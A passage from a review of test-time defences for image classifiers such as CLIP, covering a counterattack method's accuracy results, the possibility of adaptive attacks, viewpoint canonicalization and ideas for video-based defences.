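For the larger attack, the counterattack takes five steps instead of two, and clean accuracy falls to 56.0%. Even with two steps, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures falls by 10 points, which the average doesn't show. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, clean accuracy rose from 42.6% to 53.2%, a rare case of a perturbation improving recognition without a label. But random noise gave exactly the same gain, so the counterattack didn't cause it.

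Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack might get round the defence. The attack could make the picture more sensitive to noise, so that the check passes it as clean. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends the counterattack by using several views of the picture to guide it.

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) deals with unusual viewpoints instead of attacks, and it transforms the picture instead of adding a perturbation. It searches for a transformation, such as a rotation, that makes the picture more typical according to large pretrained models, then passes the result to an existing classifier or segmenter. This seems a more promising way to help with ordinary errors, because the pretrained models add knowledge that the classifier may lack.

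These tests all use still pictures. In a video, neighbouring frames usually have similar features, which gives a defence another signal that needs no label. The defence could adjust a suspicious frame until its features agree with those of the frames around it, which might undo a one-frame attack. But this would also blur real cuts between scenes, and an attacker could prepare for it by keeping the altered frame's features close to its neighbours', as Chen and colleagues did with their end cards.
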